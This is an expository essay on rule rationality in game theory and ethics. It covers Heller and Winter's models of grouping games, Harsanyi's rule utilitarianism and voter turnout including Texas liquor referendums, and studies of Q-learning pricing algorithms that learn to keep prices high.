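| Situation | Ann's gain from trade | Ben's gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Good for Ann | 5 | −1 |
| Good for Ben | −1 | 5 |
| Bad for both | −5 | −5 |

If Ann and Ben judge each situation separately, one of them always refuses, and both get 0. If they both treat the first two situations alike, trading in those and refusing in the third, each averages (5 − 1 + 0)/3 = 4/3. In effect, they look at the total gain from a trade and ignore who gets it.

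If Ben sees that Ann distinguishes between the first two situations, he knows she will agree to trade only when she gains 5. He would lose 1 in each of those trades, so he stops trading.

Heller and Winter apply the same idea to used cars. Suppose a car is worth between 0 and 1 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer. A sale at the right price would benefit both, but an owner who knows the exact value can't find a buyer. If she asks 0.3, the buyer infers that the car is worth at most 0.3 to her. On average it is then worth 0.15 to her and 0.225 to him, so he refuses. The same happens at any other price.

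Now suppose the owner treats all values between 0.2 and 0.4 alike. They average 0.3, so at a price of 0.3 she is willing to sell any car worth up to 0.4. These cars are worth an average of 0.2 to owners and 0.3 to buyers, so buyers are just willing to pay that price, and 40% of cars sell. If the owner instead treated all values between 0.5 and 1 alike, every car would sell.

The owner sometimes sells a car worth nearly 0.4 to her for 0.3, which is a bad act but part of a good rule. The rule works only if the buyer knows that she really is vague, because an owner who was only pretending would keep every car worth more than 0.3 to her, and buyers would face the same problem as before.

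### Another reason to refuse a low offer

Heller and Winter use a bargaining example to explain refusals in the ultimatum game without appealing to pride. Half the time, Ann and Ben play an ultimatum game over one dollar. The other half of the time, Ben can refuse Ann's offer and make a counteroffer, which she must accept or reject.

If Ann and Ben treat the games separately, the player who makes the last offer gets everything. In the ultimatum game, Ann offers Ben nothing, and he accepts because refusing would also leave him with nothing. In the longer game, she offers him the whole dollar, since he could refuse anything less and claim it all in the next round. Each averages half a dollar.

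If they treat the games alike, Ben refuses any offer below half a dollar, because refusing gets him nothing in the ultimatum game and the whole dollar in the longer one, an average of half a dollar. Ann gets nothing if he refuses, so she offers half in both games. An experimenter who saw only the ultimatum game would observe equal splits and a responder who turns down anything less.

But the equal split depends on the two games being equally likely. If 80% of the games were ultimatum games, refusing would bring Ben only 0.2 on average, so he would accept a fifth of the money. Heller and Winter have no data on how often people face each kind of bargaining. They also acknowledge that laboratory players respond to the number of rounds, though much less than subgame perfection predicts.

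A bigger problem is that grouping the games benefits nobody here. Ann and Ben average half a dollar either way, so the model allows this equilibrium but doesn't explain why anyone would group the games rather than treat them separately.

### When separate treatment cannot last

The used-car market has no act-rational equilibrium, because a car owner who treats every value separately can't sell and would gain by being a little vague. The earlier examples do have such an equilibrium, but Heller and Winter constructed a simpler one that doesn't. The following story is invented, but the payoffs are theirs. Ann can treat Ben fairly or use one of two tricks, and Ben can trust her or be wary. They play one of two equally likely games, and a different trick works in each.

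| | Ben trusts | Ben is wary |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is fair** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Ann uses the trick that works** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann uses the trick that fails** | 7, 0 | −2, 1 |

If Ann keeps the games separate, she always uses the trick that works, because it brings her 1 more than being fair, whatever Ben does. Ben is therefore wary, and both get 1.

If Ann groups the games, she can't match the trick to the game. Either trick then earns her an average of 8.5 if Ben trusts her and −0.5 if he is wary. Being fair earns more in both cases, 9 and 0, so she will be fair. Ben, who has seen how she groups the games, trusts her, and both get 9. Treating the games separately can't be an equilibrium because Ann would always switch to grouping them.

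Ann would also get 9 if she could commit to being fair before Ben chose. Heller and Winter show that this connection is general. They call a game Stackelberg-stable if it has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets at least what he could secure by committing first. If every game in the mix is stable, an act-rational equilibrium exists. Conversely, any unstable game can be combined with stable ones to form a mix that has no act-rational equilibrium.

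Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are all stable because neither player benefits from revealing their move first. Heller and Winter predict that Nash equilibrium should describe behaviour better in stable games. They cite evidence that it describes behaviour well in zero-sum games and in coordination games.

But the prisoner's dilemma is stable too, because a player who commits to cooperating only invites the other to defect. Yet about half of beginners cooperate in it, as Binmore's work on norms shows. The theory can accommodate this because stability guarantees only that an act-rational equilibrium exists, and people may not play it, so the prediction is much looser than it first appears.

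### If nobody can see the rule

The gains from grouping described so far all depend on a partner seeing the grouping and responding to it. Suppose instead that groupings are invisible, and that the players' behaviour in some game is not a Nash equilibrium. At least one player could then do better in that game with a different act. He can separate that game from the rest and take the better act there, changing nothing else, and his partner won't respond to the new grouping because he can't see it. So when groupings are completely invisible, the only equilibria are act-rational ones.

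Heller and Winter also consider partners who see a player's grouping with some probability q. Let g be what a player gains on average by secretly separating the games, and L what he loses if his partner notices. Grouping survives if

g(1 − q) ≤ Lq, or q ≥ g/(g + L).

| Example | Gain if unseen (g) | Loss if seen (L) | Smallest q that sustains grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, at even odds | 0.25 | 8.5 | 1/35 |
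| Trade | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/5 |
| Fairness and tricks | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| Bargaining | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

(Heller and Winter put the thresholds for trade and for the game with tricks at 1/4 and 1/8, but the gains and losses they give imply these slightly lower figures.)

The prisoner's dilemma example is surprisingly robust, since a 3% chance of being seen is enough to sustain the equilibrium. In the bargaining example, even a 1% chance of escaping notice breaks it. If Ben secretly separates the games, he can accept half in the ultimatum game and claim everything in the longer one, for an average of 0.75. If Ann notices, he still averages 0.5, so he loses nothing by trying. This is a problem for the theory because the bargaining example is the closest to the best-known experiment.

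Some rules last even when others can't see them, because nobody tests them. In another example, a chain store faces a series of possible rivals. It earns 5 from each rival that stays out, 2 from each it tolerates and 0 from each it fights. If there is always a 90% chance of another rival, the store can expect nine more. Fighting the current one and scaring off the rest brings 9 × 5 = 45, while tolerating them all brings 2 + 9 × 2 = 20. A store that knew it was facing its last rival would tolerate it, but a store that never counts its rivals will fight every time. Rivals expect this and none enters, so the store would earn nothing extra by counting, whether or not others could see it do so.

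### Do anonymous experiments meet the condition?

In ordinary life, people can often learn something about each other's rules from past behaviour, religious dress or signs of sincerity. Heller and Winter cite an experiment in which people who watched 30 seconds of conversation between players predicted the players' choices better than chance. If cooperation needs only a 3% chance that a player's rule is seen, such weak clues could be enough.

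Anonymous one-shot experiments remove even these clues, so q is zero. At most, a proposer knows roughly which offers people in his country refuse. This affects what he offers, but it doesn't give an individual responder a reason to refuse. A responder who makes an exception for the laboratory gets the same offers as everyone else and keeps the money.

Heller and Winter reply, much as Aumann does, that we should judge laboratory behaviour together with behaviour outside, where others can often see people's rules. This is plausible, but it assumes that people are unable or unwilling to put the laboratory game in a group of its own, even though nobody would see them do it. Visibility can explain why they adopted the rule, but habit, feeling or the effort of thinking has to explain why they still follow it when nobody can see.

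### When it takes effort to see and be seen

Outside the laboratory, people may have to make an effort to show their rules or read other people's. In *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality*, Rtischev (2012) asks what evolves when both activities slightly reduce a player's payoff. One population makes offers and another responds. A responder can choose to make his rule visible, and a proposer can choose to acquire the ability to read visible rules.

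Universal rule rationality undermines itself. If every responder visibly follows a tough rule, proposers can save the effort of reading rules and assume that everyone is tough. Once few proposers read rules, a responder can stop displaying one and accept whatever he is offered, because most proposers will treat him as tough anyway.

The opposite state, in which no proposer looks and no responder shows a rule, is stable. Showing a rule is a waste if no proposer looks, and proposers have no reason to look if no responder shows one. This is the only stable state in which all proposers are alike and all responders are alike, and every responder in it is act-rational.

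Rule-rational responders can still persist in a population that keeps changing. In Rtischev's numerical example, the players divide 100 units and neither can get less than 5. A proposer pays 2 units to check a responder's rule, and a responder pays 1 to show one. The proportions of each type cycle endlessly around a point where 98% of responders follow a visible rule, although only about 1% of proposers check. Those few proposers are enough to sustain the rule-following because an act-rational responder gets 95 from a proposer who assumes that he is tough, but only 5 from one who checks.

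The rule that evolves is to refuse any offer below 95, whereas offers in real experiments are around 40%, and Rtischev accepts that the model can't explain those data. In a similar trust game, visible rules make both sides better off, but the proportions still keep cycling. Rtischev concludes that act rationality is the more likely outcome because it is stable and requires simpler agents.

These results weaken Heller and Winter's argument when people must spend resources to signal their own rule or check someone else's. They matter less when following a rule also reveals it to others. For example, customers who are refused a refund learn that the shop's policy is strict, so the shop doesn't need to advertise the policy to them.

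### Grouping games to save thought

People might also group games because telling them apart takes effort. This explanation applies in an anonymous laboratory because it doesn't depend on anyone watching.

Samuelson (2001), in *Analogies, adaptation, and anomalies*, describes people who have a stock of models, or analogies, and apply whichever seems to fit best. Their capacity for reasoning is limited, so they trade off better decisions against the reasoning those decisions require. If a kind of interaction is important and distinctive enough, they develop a model finely tuned to it and appear rational. In Samuelson's model, as Heller and Winter describe it, people group different kinds of bargaining together so that they have more reasoning capacity for competitive tournaments.

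In Mengel's *Learning Across Games* (2008), players simultaneously learn how to group games and how to act in them. They become more likely to repeat groupings and acts that have earned high payoffs, and using more groups takes more thought. If this extra effort is small, players whose behaviour settles end up close to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when they treat several games alike. If no act is part of an equilibrium in more than one game, they learn to tell all the games apart.

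Small savings in thought therefore can't sustain cooperation in Heller and Winter's prisoner's dilemma. A player facing a cooperator would gain about 0.25 per game on average by treating it separately from the stag hunt. He will do so unless the mental effort of separating the games is at least as large as this gain. If it is, grouping the games and cooperating can survive even when no one can see the grouping, as long as the stag hunt is slightly more likely than the prisoner's dilemma.

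But small savings in thought can matter in bargaining. Mengel combines the ultimatum game with a longer one in which the players alternate offers until they agree. If both games are equally common and the players are very patient, there is a stable outcome in which they treat the games alike, proposers keep about two-thirds, and responders refuse anything below a third. Responders lose nothing by refusing low offers, because proposers don't make them, so even a tiny saving in thought is enough to keep the games grouped. This model has the same weakness as the one by Gale and colleagues, which is that real responders do receive low offers.

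Mengel's best example is the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost identical antiques belonging to two travellers, who each claim between $180 and $300. It pays both the lower claim, and if the claims differ, it also moves a sum R from the higher claimant to the lower one. With R at $5 or more, each traveller gains by claiming a dollar less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $180. In an experiment by Goeree and Holt, about 80% of players claimed 180 when R was 180, but about 80% claimed 300 when R was 5.

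Mengel suggests that most similar situations in everyday life have no penalty, and that people treat a penalty of $5 as if it were zero. Someone who noticed the difference could claim $299 against a claim of $300 and receive $304. A gain of $4 in a rare situation may not be worth the continual effort of watching for it, but a penalty of $180 is too large to ignore. Mengel points out that the theory could not have explained the opposite pattern, with high claims under the large penalty and low claims under the small one, whatever one assumed about effort or frequencies. However, the claim that penalty-free situations are the most common is based on intuition rather than measurement.

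### What players do when they face many games

Grimm and Mengel (2012), in *An experiment on learning in a multiple games environment*, tested whether people carry behaviour from one game to another. In each of 100 rounds, players faced a game drawn at random from a set of either two or six. Play generally converged to the unique Nash equilibrium if there were only two games or if players received extensive summary information. With six games and less information, play did not converge, and behaviour spilled over between games. Players did learn to play strategically equivalent games in the same way.

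An earlier version, *An Experiment on Learning in a Multiple Games Environment*, reports that finer groupings best explain the choices that agreed with Nash equilibrium. Players who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, made more of these choices.

These results are consistent with people grouping games because telling them apart is hard. People do it more when they have more to keep track of, and those who are good at resisting a tempting answer do better. The experiment was about how players cope with complexity, so it doesn't rule out that some people group games to influence others. To test Heller and Winter's explanation, an experimenter could let players choose their groupings and reveal them to partners in only some of the sessions. If their explanation is right, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma should be more common in those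 sessions.

The results also make it less clear which games people group together. Heller and Winter suggest that players in their first example might overlook payoff differences of up to one point. But according to Mengel, similarity in payoffs explained none of the behaviour in her experiment with Grimm, however they measured it. Heller and Winter note that the players' groupings depended on the labels of the actions. People who ignore a half-point difference between two games may therefore still treat them differently if the experimenter gives the actions different names.

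## Harsanyi's voters: a rule chosen for everyone at once

In Heller and Winter's model, each player chooses a rule for himself. John Harsanyi, who shared a Nobel prize with Selten and John Nash, asked which rule would do the most good if everyone followed it. This was a question about ethics, and he applied it to the decision whether to vote, among other problems.

Utilitarians think people should do as much good as possible, counting everyone's good equally, but they disagree about how to apply this principle. Harsanyi (1985), in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, defines act utilitarianism as the theory that the right act is the one with the highest expected social utility in the existing situation. Under rule utilitarianism, the right act is the one that conforms to the correct rule, which is the rule that would produce the most social utility, on average, if every morally motivated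 person followed it in every similar situation.

In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) bases social utility on people's preferences rather than pleasure. To judge a society impartially, one imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in it, and so prefers whatever gives its members the highest average utility. Eggleston (2017) points out in *Decision Theory* that this is an argument for act utilitarianism, though Harsanyi long advocated rule utilitarianism.

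The two theories set different maximisation problems. Let W be social utility, a the act of one act utilitarian, and b whatever everyone else does. She takes b as given and chooses the a that maximises

E[W(a, b)].

A rule utilitarian assumes that all rule utilitarians use the same rule r, while other people do z. She chooses the r that maximises

E[W(r, r, …, r, z)],

where r appears once for each rule utilitarian. When an act utilitarian considers a different act, only her own behaviour changes in the calculation. When a rule utilitarian considers a different rule, the behaviour of all rule utilitarians changes with it.

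The two theories can recommend different acts even if rules are perfectly detailed and take no effort to follow, because the best act for each person depends on what the others do.

### A measure that needs every vote

In the blog post *Consequentialism and voting*, Schwarz quotes an example Harsanyi published in 1980. A thousand voters all favour a measure, but it will pass only if they all vote. Voting takes a little time and trouble, and the voters can't communicate. Harsanyi argues that an act utilitarian will vote only if she is "reasonably sure" that the other 999 will, so a single doubter is enough to defeat the measure. Rule utilitarians all vote, because voting is the best rule for everyone to follow.

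The example doesn't specify the measure's value, so Schwarz supposes that it is worth 2,000 units to the group and that each vote costs 1. The group's total then depends on one voter as follows.

| | 998 of the others vote | All 999 others vote |
|---|---|---|
| **She votes** | −999 | 1,000 |
| **She stays at home** | −998 | −999 |

Her vote adds 1,999 units if all the others vote and wastes 1 otherwise. If q is the chance that they all vote, she should vote when 1,999q is greater than 1 − q, which means when q is above 1/2,000. Schwarz concludes that Harsanyi was wrong, because the voter can be almost certain that the measure will fail and still have good reason to vote.

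But even for a chance of 1 in 2,000, she must be very confident that each of the others will vote. Suppose she thinks each of them will vote with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that they all vote is p⁹⁹⁹, which is above 1/2,000 only if p is above 99.24%. If she thinks p is 99%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and she should stay at home. Harsanyi's conclusion is therefore more reasonable than Schwarz's calculation makes it seem.

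A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that identical act utilitarians have three Nash equilibria.

| What everyone does | Chance that the measure passes | Average social utility |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 100% | 1,000 |
| Votes with a probability of 99.24% | About 1 in 2,000 | −991 |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |

If nobody voted last time, each act utilitarian has good reason to stay at home again. Schwarz is tempted to say that rational people must aim for the best equilibrium, but he admits that standard decision theory has no such requirement. Rule utilitarians avoid the problem because they compare only cases in which they all follow the same rule.

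Voting is not always the best rule, however. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill on the day, everyone turns up only 37% of the time, and the rule of voting brings an average of −264 units. Schwarz uses this kind of case to argue that rule utilitarians would often waste their efforts, but rule utilitarians who knew the odds would choose the rule of staying at home.

### A rule that keeps some people at home

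Coate and Conlin (2002), in *Voter Turnout*, describe Harsanyi's solution for a measure that needs a fixed number of votes but, like most measures, not all of them. If everyone votes, many do so unnecessarily, but if nobody does, the measure fails. The best rule for everyone to follow is therefore to vote with some probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for example, that the measure needs 500 of the 1,000 votes, and that everything else stays the same. If each citizen votes with probability p, average social utility is

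2,000 × (chance that at least 500 people vote) − 1,000p.

| Probability that each citizen votes | Chance that the measure passes | Average social utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 51% | 525 |
| 54.4% | 99.8% | 1,451 |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 1,400 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

The best probability is about 54.4%, which produces 544 votes on average. The extra 44 votes guard against an unlucky draw. The voters could do even better if each had a number on the electoral roll. If everyone then followed the rule that only people with even numbers vote, half would vote and half would not, producing exactly 500 votes and 1,500 units.

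Act utilitarians could follow either rule too. When everyone votes with a probability of 54.4%, any one vote has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive. It therefore adds 1 unit on average, and casting it takes away 1 unit, so nobody can do more good by departing from the rule. The two amounts must be equal, because if one person could do more good by voting slightly more often, everyone could, and the rule would not have been the best one.

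Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, distinguishes the question of whether a group of act utilitarians can achieve the best results available to the group from the question of whether they are certain to. In these elections they can, but they may also settle into an equilibrium in which they stay home. Rule utilitarianism thus provides a way to choose among equilibria, which the folk theorem does not.

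### When breaking the rule would do more good

Critics of rule utilitarianism ask why anyone who cares about doing good should obey a rule when breaking it would do more good. If a voter hears on the radio that 600 people have already voted, her vote achieves nothing. The easy reply is that the best rule includes an exception for people who know this. But if rules can include every such exception, rule utilitarianism may require the same acts as act utilitarianism. Harsanyi notes that the philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons tried to show that the two theories are equivalent.

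Harsanyi's main answer is that rules affect what other people expect and therefore how they act. He illustrates this with promises. Suppose a builder can do work that benefits people by 100 units overall, and the customer promises to pay when it is finished. By then, the customer could add another 20 units by giving the money to someone poorer. A builder who expects the customer to do that won't start, so a rule of breaking promises whenever it does more good produces 0 units instead of 100. As with the family that refuses to pay ransoms, the rule changes which situations arise.

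Regan (1985) replies in *On Preferences and Promises* that act utilitarians can make useful promises too. He imagines two friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree to have lunch on Monday. Damon wakes up that day with a hangover, can't reach Pythias, and goes back to bed. Harsanyi believes that ordinary morality excuses broken promises only in rare cases, but Regan thinks most people, including Pythias, would excuse Damon. Even if Pythias knows that a hangover would keep Damon at home, it makes sense for Pythias to go as long as there is roughly a 50% chance that Damon will come.

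On this view, a promise moves people from an equilibrium in which neither goes to the restaurant to one in which both go unless something comes up. Regan admits this is puzzling, since Damon and Pythias each go because they expect the other to. He thinks logic doesn't rule out a few words creating such expectations, and that whether they can depends on the particular people involved.

Friends meeting for lunch are an easy case, because both want the same thing once each expects the other to come. The builder's customer, however, has a reason to break his promise even if the builder has kept his side. Regan answers that people rely on reputation and the law for commercial promises. He points out that a department store would need these even if its customers were scrupulous rule-followers, because it can't know that they are. This is a convincing account of how business works, but it also means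 that reputation and the law provide much of the assurance that Harsanyi attributed to rule utilitarianism.

### Who else is following the rule?

Harsanyi allows that some people may not be rule utilitarians. He distinguishes between "flexible" people, who adopt the best joint strategy, and "rigid" people, whose behaviour the flexible people take as given. Regan objects that Harsanyi doesn't explain how flexible people are to recognise one another.

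The best rule depends on how many people follow it. In the election that needs 500 votes, suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 citizens are rule utilitarians and the rest always stay at home. If the 600 each vote with a probability of 54.4%, only about 326 of them turn up and the measure fails, so they should vote with a probability of about 87.5%. But if all 1,000 citizens are rule utilitarians and vote with that probability, about 875 turn up, over 300 more than needed.

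Knowing that other people are sensible and kind isn't enough, because a kind person might be an act utilitarian or follow a religious code. Each person therefore needs an instruction such as "find out who else is following this instruction, then follow the best rule with them". Because the instruction refers to itself, Regan worries that it might lead to an endless regress. He argues that the problem can be solved in principle and builds his own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, on the solution. In this theory, each person identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given what people outside it will do.

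Harsanyi considered such coordination problems rare and unimportant, whereas Regan thinks they arise whenever people vote, pay taxes or obey a regulation. In practice, a rule utilitarian voter would need only a decent estimate of the numbers, without identifying anyone. But past turnout is only a rough guide to those numbers, because it includes an unknown number of people who voted for other reasons.

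### Commitment, and what Aumann changes

Harsanyi's rule utilitarians are committed to their moral strategy, even if some of the acts it requires would do less good on their own. A game theorist can object that people don't become committed just by deciding that it would be useful. Once the builder has finished, his trust has already had its good effects, and the customer can do more good by giving the money away than by paying him. Subgame perfection excludes a promise to pay unless paying is the best choice when the bill arrives. In Binmore's account, a norm lasts only if it selects a Nash equilibrium of everyday life, so resolving to follow a rule isn't enough to create a commitment there either.

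Harsanyi could reply that he is telling morally motivated people what to do, not explaining where their motivation comes from. That is a fair answer in ethics, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use his theory to explain behaviour, especially when people care mainly about themselves.

Suppose the citizens in the election that needs 500 votes are selfish, and each gets 2 of the measure's 2,000 units. If everyone votes with a probability of 54.4%, each gains about 1.45 on average. But someone who stays at home while the others follow the rule gains almost 2. If everyone stays at home for this reason, the measure fails and they all get 0. The best common rule was an equilibrium among act utilitarians, but among selfish people it resembles cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

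Aumann's distinction has the same form as the utilitarian one, but his rule maximises the agent's own payoff u instead of social utility W, and he describes how people behave instead of telling them how they should. He judges a rule by how well it serves the person who follows it, treating other people's behaviour as part of the situation, whereas Harsanyi judges it by what would happen if everyone followed it.

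Because of this last difference, Aumann can't simply adopt Harsanyi's explanation of voting. Someone who follows a rule of voting in every election will almost never change a result, so on Aumann's account the rule has to benefit him in some other way, perhaps by earning him his neighbours' good opinion. Without such a benefit, individual learning should gradually eliminate the habit. Competition between groups could preserve a rule that is good for everyone, as it preserved cooperation in Efferson and colleagues' simulations, but someone would have to show that it has done so for voting.

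### Liquor referendums in Texas

Economists have nevertheless used Harsanyi's idea to explain turnout. In the standard model, a person votes if

pB + d > c,

where p is the chance that his vote is decisive, B is what he gains if his side wins, c is the cost of voting, and d is the satisfaction of doing his duty. In a large election p is tiny, so d has to explain nearly all of the turnout. But if d is just whatever makes people vote, the model explains very little. Harsanyi's theory gives duty some content, because it implies that whether a person ought to vote depends on the election.

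Coate and Conlin tested a version of this with 363 local referendums held between 1976 and 1996 in parts of Texas that banned all retail sales of alcohol. The data are unusually suitable because the proposals were similar and most referendums took place separately from other elections. Turnout averaged 36% and ranged from under 10% to over 75%.

In their model, people on each side follow the rule that would be best for their own side if everyone on it did the same. The rule takes the form "vote if it costs you no more than γ". If voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and c, a share γ/c of supporters vote, at an average cost of γ/2. Supporters therefore choose the γ that maximises

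πb − γ²/(2c),

where b is what each gains if the referendum passes and π is the chance that it does. Opponents solve a similar problem, and in equilibrium each side's rule is best given the other's.

To see how much turnout this can produce, suppose that winning is worth $11 to each person on either side and that voting costs range from $0 to $30. The sides are equally strong on average, with a typical uncertainty about their exact sizes (a Beta(2, 2) distribution). The model's formula then gives γ = √(0.375 × 11 × 30), or about $11.10, so 37% of people vote. Some of them give up $11 worth of time for a win worth $11 to them, which a selfish person would do only if he were sure his vote would decide the result. The rule makes sense for the side as a whole because each person's vote helps everyone on it.

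In their 2002 working paper, Coate and Conlin estimated the model using characteristics such as the local share of Baptists, the type of proposal and the weather on the day. The model accounted for 54% of the variation in turnout for the proposals and 49% of the variation in turnout against them. They compared it with a model in which people are more likely to vote the more strongly they feel, and with another in which people are more likely to vote if they expect many others to agree with them. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit for which higher is better, was 749 for the rule-utilitarian model, 704 for the strength-of-feeling model and 692 for the popularity model. Both differences were statistically significant. In the published version, *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* (Coate and Conlin, 2004), their model also outperformed a simple model of expressive voting.

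*The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections* (Coate, Conlin and Moro, 2008) tests the model in which people vote in the hope of being decisive. The model predicted turnout in Texas liquor referendums fairly well, but it predicted closer results than occurred, and a simple expressive model outperformed it.

Still, a good fit doesn't show that Texans were following a rule of this kind. Coate and Conlin acknowledge that their data can't distinguish rule-following from each side jointly deciding which of its members should vote. Community leaders who pressed people to turn out might also produce the same figures. The voters in the model aren't rule utilitarians in Harsanyi's sense either, since they care only about their own side. According to the estimates, only 39 of the 363 referendums were worth holding once the costs of voting are included.

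### Ethical voters and their rivals

*A Theory of Participation in Elections* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) stays closer to Harsanyi. Its ethical voters want what is best for society, but Harsanyi's theory has difficulty explaining turnout when there are two candidates. If all rule utilitarians agreed on the better candidate, they would need hardly any votes to elect him, so the best rule would keep nearly everyone at home. Feddersen and Sandroni therefore assume two groups that disagree about which candidate is better for society. Each group follows the rule it considers best for society, given what the other group does.

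This model predicts high turnout even though no single vote is ever decisive. It also avoids Harsanyi's unexplained commitment, because ethical voters get a payoff from doing their duty and vote only when it exceeds the cost of voting. But that payoff makes voting act-rational for anyone with a strong enough sense of duty. People do what the rule requires because of a social preference.

High turnout may not require a rule. *Altruism and Voting* describes a model in which people care about others but have no sense of duty or cooperation. If the share of altruists is uncertain, this model can make the same predictions for large elections as Feddersen and Sandroni's. A vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger electorate, but it also affects more people, and an altruist counts the benefit to all of them. If everyone knows the share of altruists, however, turnout is typically close to zero.

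The rule-utilitarian models also have trouble accounting for people who care more than others on their side. One more vote helps the side equally whoever casts it, so under the best rule the people who vote are those who find voting least burdensome, regardless of how much they care. Grillo shows that this makes voters' own preferences irrelevant to whether they vote, contrary to the evidence. He proposes a "Kantian" voter, who chooses what would be best for himself if everyone acted on the same principle. Alger and Laslier (2021), in *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, explore a similar morality with an evolutionary basis.

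A Kantian voter cares about his own payoff, as Aumann's voter does, but assumes, as Harsanyi's does, that everyone follows the same rule. In the election that needs 500 votes, he would also vote with a probability of 54.4%, because his average gain is a thousandth of the total. But he could gain more by staying at home while the others voted, so an evolutionary explanation has to show why people who reason this way are not gradually replaced by people who don't.

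## Pricing algorithms trained against one another

Researchers who train pricing algorithms in a simulated market choose the situations, the reward and the length of the training, and they can read the finished rule line by line. They can also test how well the rule does in a situation it was not trained for. With people, nobody can go back and measure how often our ancestors met the same partner twice, or which bargains led someone to refuse low offers.

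### Learning a table of prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and in every round each firm chooses one of 15 prices. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223. If they maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist would, each would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337.

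Each firm's prices come from a program that uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards by trial and error. The program has a table with 225 rows, one for each pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last round, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next. Each cell contains an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with profits counting 5% less for each round of delay. Training repeats four steps:

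1. The program finds the row for the last round's prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or, some of the time, a random price.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's price, which determine the next row.
4. It moves the estimate for the price it charged 15% of the way towards a target, which is the profit plus 95% of the highest estimate in the next row.

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest estimate in the next row is 6. The target is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, so the new estimate is 5.15.

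At first all prices are random, but random choices gradually become rarer. Training ends when the highest estimate in every row has stayed in the same column for 100,000 rounds, which takes between about 400,000 rounds and several million. The result is a rule in the sense of r(s), because it assigns one price to each of the 225 situations. The program learned this rule, which nobody wrote, from the profits that different prices earned in training against a second program that was also learning.

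### High prices and what supports them

In a representative set of 1,000 sessions, the trained programs each earned about 0.32 per round on average, capturing 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make. They did not communicate and had not been instructed to collude. The share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other lowered its own price in the next round, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the firm's total profit. Under the market's demand formula, each firm earns 0.323 if both charge 1.78. A firm that drops to 1.60 earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. The rival responds with a price of about 1.54 on average, and if both firms charge that in the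 next round, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than at the old price and more than twice what the firm gained from the cut.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude in the economist's sense, which requires punishments that keep firms from cutting prices. When punishment could not work, because future profits counted for little or the programs could not take past prices into account, the programs priced much more competitively and most of the extra profit disappeared.

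Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same high prices and the same response to a price cut, but they dispute that the response is a punishment. When they forced one program to raise its price, which helps the rival, the rival still lowered its price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, the two programs' tables led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so the return to high prices would follow any disturbance.

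Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After a small price cut, both prices fall further before they recover, and Calvano and colleagues think this would be odd if the system were merely settling back into place. But it would not be odd if the tables set fairly low prices after nearly every combination of prices except the pair's usual one, and Calvano and colleagues report that the tables' prices are fairly competitive on average.

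A response that follows every disturbance can still make price cuts unprofitable. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, a one-round cut lost money 92% of the time. But a firm could plan several moves ahead, for instance by undercutting the rival again while the rival's price was recovering. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each trained table, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own rule. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping test, the best plan earned 10.4% more.

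This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reported an average loss of 0.2% from imperfect play and very little scope for exploiting the trained programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% covers only single price changes from the usual situation. If so, prices stay high partly because neither program ever tried the better plan. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a related result, in which simple programs charged competitive prices if they received feedback on every possible price, and high prices if they received it only for the price they had charged.

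Other methods may produce something closer to real punishment. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), paired neural-network programs each had to sell off a financial holding. When the researchers made one program depart from its plan at the first step, the other sold faster, and the program that departed lost more than it could have gained. This happened in all ten pairs, though the researchers tested only that one departure. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning sometimes learned collusive prices that were best responses to each other, and did so much faster.

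### Meeting a new rival

A firm could hardly train a Q-learning program in a real market. If prices changed once an hour, a million rounds would take 114 years, and the firm would lose money on random prices for much of that time. The firm would have to train the program in a simulation first, and the program would then face rivals that had trained elsewhere.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of programs in a similar market with 20 prices, then matched programs from separate pairs. The training sessions differed only in their random numbers. They also switched off learning, so that each program followed its finished table. On average, the new pairs earned about as much as they would have in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, however long they played.

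| Study | Past prices the rule uses | Collusion with training partner | Collusion with new rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Both firms' | 85% | About 20% at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Both firms' | 70% to 87% | About 0% |
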